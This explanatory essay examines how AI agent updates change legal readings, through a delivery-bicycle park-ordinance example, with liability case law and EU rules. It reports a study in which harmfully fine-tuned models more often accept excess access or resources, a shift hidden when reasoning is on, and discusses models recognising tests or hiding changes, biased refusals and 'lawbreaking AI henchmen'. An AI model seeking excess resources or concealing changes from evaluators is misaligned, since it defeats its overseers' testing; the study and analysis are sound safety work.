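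When a judge has to be replaced, Zhang and Yang recommend first testing the new one on a set of sample items, which takes about 200 judgments. If the scores have only shifted up or down together, the company can adjust for that. If the new judge ranks the items differently, the company has to score everything again. If it can't tell good items from bad, the company shouldn't use it. The company can run old and new agents' replies through the replacement judge together if it has kept them.

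### What the disposition instrument missed when reasoning was on

Kaplan's most surprising result concerns the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, which many companies shorten or turn off to save money. He trained copies of one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice. Some copies saw only correct advice, while others saw a mix of correct and subtly harmful advice. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Kaplan then asked the copies questions unrelated to medicine, including whether they would take on more access or resources than their task required.

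With reasoning on, a copy of the model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful gave the acceptable answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than the copy trained on correct advice, which is well within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Testing the model in its usual setting, with reasoning on, had missed a large change caused by the training. Even a few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of that change.

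Kaplan is not sure why. His training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mostly how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training another chance to take effect. He tested two small models that he had deliberately altered, not updates from a provider, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what version B would do.

Suppose the company tests version B with full reasoning, approves it, and later shortens the reasoning to get routes faster. The couriers then depend on legal readings that nobody has tested. The company should run the suite at every reasoning setting the agent might use, and run it again before changing a setting.

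### Open questions, leaked questions and models that recognise a test

For an open legal question, the suite can show that the reading has changed but can't score the change. While the law is unsettled on whether the cargo bicycle is a "vehicle", nobody can mark either answer as an error. Versions also seem most likely to differ on open questions, and dropping these would leave only the readings that matter least. The company can keep open questions in a separate list, with no expected answers, and send one to the lawyer whenever its reading changes. It can also check that version B treats similar cases alike.

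If the test questions that have answers leak into a later model's training text, that model may memorize the answers and score well without reading the law any better. Akarajaradwong and colleagues never publish the 500 cases they use to rank models, and the cases they do release carry a marker string so that developers can filter them out of training data. The delivery company can also keep its suite private, but if it rents its model, it has to send the questions to the provider for every test. It should check what the contract lets the provider do with them and write some new cases for each update.

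A less obvious leak can occur inside the company if its engineers adjust the agent's instructions after each test until the score improves. The instructions will then gradually fit those 200 questions and not necessarily the law. The engineers should adjust the instructions using one part of the suite and keep the rest for the final decision.

A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. He found no sign that this had affected his results, since answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed as much as answers to the others. But he didn't study a model that deliberately hides a change, so his results are little evidence about one. He suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use. The delivery company could do this by giving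 version B a copy of each day's real orders for a few weeks, without letting it direct any couriers, and comparing its routes with version A's. Many orders wouldn't raise a legal question, so this would take longer than running the suite, but version B would have less reason to treat the orders as a test.

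## Who answers when versions or vendors read the same statute differently

Suppose the delivery company installs version B without testing it. Couriers start riding through the park, and an officer stops a cargo bicycle and fines the company. The company contests the fine, so a judge must decide whether the ordinance covers the bicycle. The judge will consider the ordinance's words, its purpose and any earlier rulings. Neither version's reading has any authority in court, though the company's lawyer may borrow an argument from version B.

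If the judge holds that the bicycle is a vehicle, the company has been breaking the ordinance about 200 times a day since the update. If the judge holds that it isn't, the company owes nothing, but version A's detour wasted eight minutes a trip, or almost 27 hours of couriers' time a day, and nobody will compensate the company for that.

The detour could even have put the company in breach of contract, for example by making a courier miss a promised delivery time. Under American contract law, a party that fails to perform because it misunderstands its legal rights generally bears that risk. The company couldn't excuse a late delivery by citing a ban that doesn't apply to its bicycles.

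The company also cannot pass the fine on to its agent, because AI agents owe no legal duties today. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that designing a system to comply with the law does not relieve its developer or user of responsibility.

### Mistakes of law and reliance on officials

If version B is wrong, the company that acts on its reading has made a mistake of law, which generally isn't an excuse. The company is like a courier who knows he is in the park but thinks a cargo bicycle isn't a vehicle. If the courier instead thought the path was outside the park, that would be a mistake of fact, which is sometimes an excuse.

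A reasonable misreading of the law is rarely an excuse. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), a guard at a federal prison had carried a loaded pistol in a Manhattan club. New York law exempted guards at "any penal correctional institution" from its gun ban, and he took this to include federal prisons. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the charge. An appeal court disagreed, and New York's highest court upheld the guard's conviction, both by split votes. The majority in the highest court feared that excusing such mistakes would encourage people to stay ignorant of the law. The guard was not excused even though a judge shared his reading, so the delivery company can hardly expect to be excused for relying on version B's.

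American courts usually take the same approach in civil cases. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a law firm told a homeowner that it would assume her debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. Courts were divided on whether the debt collection statute let a firm require a written dispute. The US Supreme Court held that the statute's exception for some good-faith errors does not cover misreading the statute itself.

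The main exception covers people who relied on an official statement of the law. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, gives them a defence if their reliance was reasonable and the statement later turned out to be wrong. The statement must come from a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an official interpretation by the public body responsible for that law.

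*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) applied a similar principle to "near", a word as vague as "vehicle". State law banned demonstrations "near" a courthouse. Police officials in Baton Rouge let demonstrators gather across the street, about 100 feet away, and the state later convicted their leader of breaking the ban. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the officials had in effect told the demonstrators that this spot was not "near" the courthouse.

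A vendor's model doesn't fit the exception because the vendor holds no public office and has no responsibility for the park ordinance. If its model's answers counted as official statements, a company could buy a defence by subscribing to the right product. Even a private lawyer's advice generally falls outside the exception, although it can help show good faith where an offence requires a deliberate violation. The debt collection statute in *Jerman* makes the same distinction by protecting anyone who follows the responsible agency's advisory opinion in good faith.

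A chatbot run by the government is a harder case. In 2024 reporters found that New York City's official chatbot was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which state law forbids. An employer who relied on that answer could argue that it came from the city. But the city doesn't administer the state's law on tips, and it warned users that the chatbot's answers might be wrong, which makes reliance less reasonable. The employer would also need a record of what the chatbot answered that day. The delivery company would be much safer relying on dated guidance from the town's parks department than on any chatbot, which is another reason to pin official sources.

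### A company held to its chatbot's statement

A company can also be liable for what its agent tells other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused a refund.

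Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

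Suppose the delivery company's agent tells a florist that cargo bicycles may use the park path, and the florist sends one and gets a fine. *Moffatt* would support the florist's claim even if the company blamed the update. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of a website was accurate. Similarly, a florist who got different answers before and after an update could not know which version to trust.

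The decision has limits as a precedent. A small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot had misstated the airline's own refund policy, not a public law. Courts have traditionally been less willing to protect someone who relies on a business's view of the law, because anyone can look up the law. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, offering no information about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it never produced. A company that could show it tested carefully before each update would have a better argument that it took reasonable care.

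### Whether version A's refusals show that the company knew

Many minor ordinances don't require the town to prove what an offender knew, so the fine for riding through the park may be the same either way. But some laws punish only knowing or wilful violations, or punish them more severely. Under such a law, a prosecutor could point out that the company's agent had refused to use the park for months before the update.

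The US Supreme Court has considered both what a company believed and what it could reasonably have believed. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), an insurer had misread an unclear statute on credit reports, and no appeal court or agency had given guidance on it. The Court held that the insurer had not acted recklessly, because its reading was objectively reasonable. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned a different statute, on false claims for government money. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes, and were accused of reporting higher prices than many customers paid. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous. The Court held unanimously that the ambiguity did not protect them if they actually believed their claims were false.

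Under the rule in *SuperValu*, version A's refusals would matter only as evidence of what people at the company believed. Courts usually attribute knowledge to a company through its employees. The refusals therefore prove very little if nobody read them, but much more if a manager read version A's explanation, thought it was right, and then switched to version B to avoid them.

This gives companies a reason not to test updates, because a test that finds a changed reading also creates a record that someone saw it. I doubt skipping tests is a good strategy. A company still has to pay for ordinary violations, and American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. If it does test, a lawyer's dated note explaining why version B's reading seemed correct would be good evidence that the company acted honestly.

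### The EU's new product liability rules

In the European Union, a pedestrian hit by a cargo bicycle in the park may soon be able to claim compensation from the software's maker. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which left out products marketed on that day, and an amendment in May 2026 corrected this.

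The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here in its final text before signature, has explanatory recitals that treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, even if customers reach the system over the internet. The recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so a vendor might argue that a mistaken answer about an ordinance is only information. That argument is weaker when the agent uses the answer to plan a route and sends a courier along it.

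Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they first sold the product. The European Union's directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A provider therefore couldn't escape liability for version B by proving that version A was safe. It also loses the defence if it fails to supply an update needed for safety, so it could still be liable if it left version A unchanged.

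The delivery company could count as a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use. It could also become one by substantially modifying someone else's agent outside the original maker's control, for example by connecting it to another vendor's model. Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or changes a hazard or raises the level of risk. A new reading that sends heavy bicycles among pedestrians could plausibly meet both conditions.

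According to the European Union's recitals, a product that an update has substantially modified counts as newly marketed on the day of the modification. An agent that went on sale in early 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it in 2027.

Even so, the directive concerns safety, not legal accuracy. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the ordinance exists to protect pedestrians, version B's misreading would help the injured pedestrian's case. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work. Purely financial loss and discrimination don't qualify by themselves, so the directive gives no remedy for the company's fine or for a welfare claim that an agent wrongly rejects.

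The rules on evidence would help the pedestrian. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product lacks the logging that the law requires. But releasing an update doesn't by itself show that the previous version was defective. American courts have a similar rule against using later safety measures to prove earlier negligence. Without such rules, a manufacturer that corrected a misreading would in effect be admitting liability for it.

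### Planned changes under the AI Act and at the FDA

The EU's AI Act regulates changes to "high-risk" AI systems before they cause harm. A provider must assess such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

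These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

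An agent that plans delivery routes is probably not high-risk, unless it also assigns work according to couriers' behaviour or personal traits. An agent that decides who qualifies for public benefits is high-risk, as is one that helps a court interpret the law and apply it to facts. Suppose a new model starts counting a lodger's rent as "household income", and a benefits agent rejects thousands of people it used to accept. The agent's purpose hasn't changed, but the provider would have to ask whether the new reading puts it below the accuracy standard it was assessed against, and whether the initial assessment covered such a change.

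For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Replacing one finished model with another may not count as continued learning, but the general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes. A provider could try to plan for new models from the start by listing the legal terms it will retest and naming who decides when a reading changes. A vague statement that the model may change would be a poor plan, because nobody could assess the effects of the change.

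The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this approach further for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process.

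The FDA's rules don't apply to a routing agent, but the delivery company could copy the format. The company's plan might allow a new version to explain its routes differently but require a lawyer's approval before it uses any route the old version rejected on legal grounds. The company could draw the rest of the plan from its own update tests.

None of these three sets of rules covers the American town in the park example, so the injured pedestrian would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. In many states, breaking a safety law is evidence or proof of negligence, so the judge's reading of "vehicle" could settle much of her case. She could also argue that the company was careless to install version B without testing it. The company might try to recover any damages it pays from its vendor, but vendors' standard terms often limit what they owe.

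Liability may not change companies' behaviour much if insurers pay the claims. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that insurance encourages safer conduct only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help their customers reduce it, and that this seems not to have worked well in cybersecurity. Model updates would make pricing harder, since the insured agent may start to read the law differently during the policy term.

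### Like cases and different vendors

People can also get different treatment on the same day because two organisations use different vendors. One courier company might send its cargo bicycles through the park while its rival sends them around it. The stakes are higher if two welfare offices use different models and one approves a claim that the other would reject.

Human officials also treat similar cases differently. A 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one immigration judge and 88 per cent before another in the same building. Replacing officials with several vendors' models could therefore reduce inequality overall, but applicants probably wouldn't know which model decided their case, whereas they do know which judge did.

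American courts can set aside a government agency's decision if it treats similar cases differently without a good reason, and using different vendors is not a good reason. Private companies have no general duty to treat everyone alike, but discrimination law still applies to them. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes how an agent might learn on its own to associate men with violent crime, and then refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman. A company that changes vendors could unintentionally acquire a bias like this, and a test of how the agent reads the law would miss it unless the test repeated the same questions with the person's sex changed.

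### Choosing a model for its permissive reading

A company can also use the differences between vendors to its advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for lawbreaking AI henchmen. An AI that reads statutes permissively would be easier to sell than a henchman because it looks law-abiding. It still refuses any action it classifies as illegal, but it puts fewer actions in that category.

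A company can easily shop for a favourable reading. Suppose each of five models has a 30 per cent chance of reading an unclear rule in the company's favour, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The company could then choose that model and truthfully say that its agent follows the law as the agent reads it. Vendors' readings are not actually independent, which lowers the figure, but a company can also try different prompts.

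This would have little legal benefit. The judge would still apply the ordinance, and if the company's managers thought the other models were right, its search would be strong evidence against it under a rule like the one in *SuperValu*. The danger is greater where nobody is likely to sue. Companies that avoid refusals would gain an advantage over stricter competitors, and vendors would have a reason to make their next models more permissive.

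Auditing has a similar problem, because a company may look for an accountant who will approve its figures. American securities rules let a listed company change auditors but require it to disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor and certain accounting questions it discussed with the new one before hiring it. A comparable rule for agents in high-stakes work could require a company to record which actions the old model refused on legal grounds in the months before a switch.

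### Two agents that disagree about one transaction

Suppose a café inside the park has its own agent, which runs on another vendor's model and orders coffee for delivery by cargo bicycle along the path. The delivery company's agent, still on version A, refuses because it reads the ordinance as a ban. If the agents can't agree on another route, the sale fails, even though both businesses want it and the delivery may be legal.

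The café's agent might ask other carriers until one accepts. This has the same effect as shopping for a permissive model, though nobody has chosen to do that. The strict agent loses the order, and the delivery still goes through the park by bicycle.

Letting either agent win by sounding more certain would be unwise. The delivery agent answers to its own principal for its conduct, so it should change its reading only if the café's agent points it to something it can check, such as a ruling or a notice from the parks department. Without such a source, the two businesses need a person to decide. They could name that person in their contract, along with the sources both agents must use. Agreement between the agents also proves little, because both could be wrong, and a court may then refuse to enforce the deal.

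### The opposite danger of one shared reading

Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that using the same model for every agent could produce a "legal monoculture". The best models perform noticeably better than the rest, so agents in very different jobs are likely to run on a few of them. For example, an agent that drafts legislation and one that writes judicial opinions could share a model, and both would inherit its style of legal reasoning, values and peculiar mistakes. Kolt is mainly concerned with agents that make law, but a shared model could cause the same problem among agents that only have to follow the law.

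Suppose a model misreads one rule in ten. If 100 companies use 100 independent models, about ten companies will misread any given rule. If they all share one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 will misread it. The average number of errors is the same, but with a shared model the errors happen all at once. A hundred companies that break the same safety rule on the same day could do much more damage than ten.

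A shared error is also harder to notice. If two independent models each misread one yes-or-no rule in ten, they will disagree on 18 per cent of rules, which alerts someone to the problem, and make the same mistake on only 1 per cent. Two companies using the same model would both misread 10 per cent of rules and, apart from random variation, would never disagree, so they would get no warning. Real vendors fall somewhere between these cases, since models from different companies often read unclear points the same way.

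Uniformity has advantages. Kolt acknowledges in a note that AI agents might produce more consistent laws, which could strengthen the rule of law. One shared model would also make it pointless to shop for a permissive reading, and its vendor could correct a mistake for everyone at once. But it would give a single company great influence over how people apply the law in practice. I don't think consistency justifies that, especially since a published official source could provide much of that consistency.

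### Disclosure, version logs and common references

Disclosure would at least let people find out which model affected them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposes letting outsiders see the instructions developers use in production and the design decisions about which law a system follows. It also proposes registering AI models much as companies are registered. Carvão and colleagues want government agencies to document the model, its version, how they prompt it and how they checked it. This information could let a rejected welfare applicant argue, rather than only suspect, that an update caused the rejection.

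Knowing a model's name and version doesn't show how it reads "vehicle". Publishing its readings would be more useful, but a public table of what each vendor's model permits would also help people choose the one that allows what they want to do. A sensible compromise is to give regulators and courts the detailed readings, and to tell the people affected which model was used and how to challenge the result.

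Version logs cost little to keep and are useful whichever rules apply. They make it possible to trace a misreading, though they don't prevent one. For each consequential decision, a log should record the model and version, the prompt, the legal text supplied, the answer and what the agent then did. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues also discusses recording an agent's reasoning, since people need to know why it acted in order to assign liability or contest its decision. That record should be treated with some caution because an agent's explanations can be unreliable. Logs can be used as evidence against the company that keeps them, but they can also show that it followed official guidance.

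Common references address the disagreement more directly. If the parks department published a dated ruling that cargo bicycles are vehicles, the company and its competitors could give it to version A, version B or another vendor's model. The company would also have a much better claim to have relied on an official statement. If the ruling were wrong, every agent would repeat the error, but people would know who issued the ruling and could challenge it in court, which they can't do with a reading that emerged from training.

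Companies can share such a source and still use different models. If two models give different answers about how the ruling applies, say to a bicycle with its motor switched off, the department can see what it needs to clarify. Getting officials to do this work is the difficulty. A small town won't issue rulings on every word in its ordinances, so companies will have to interpret the rest themselves and accept the legal risk.
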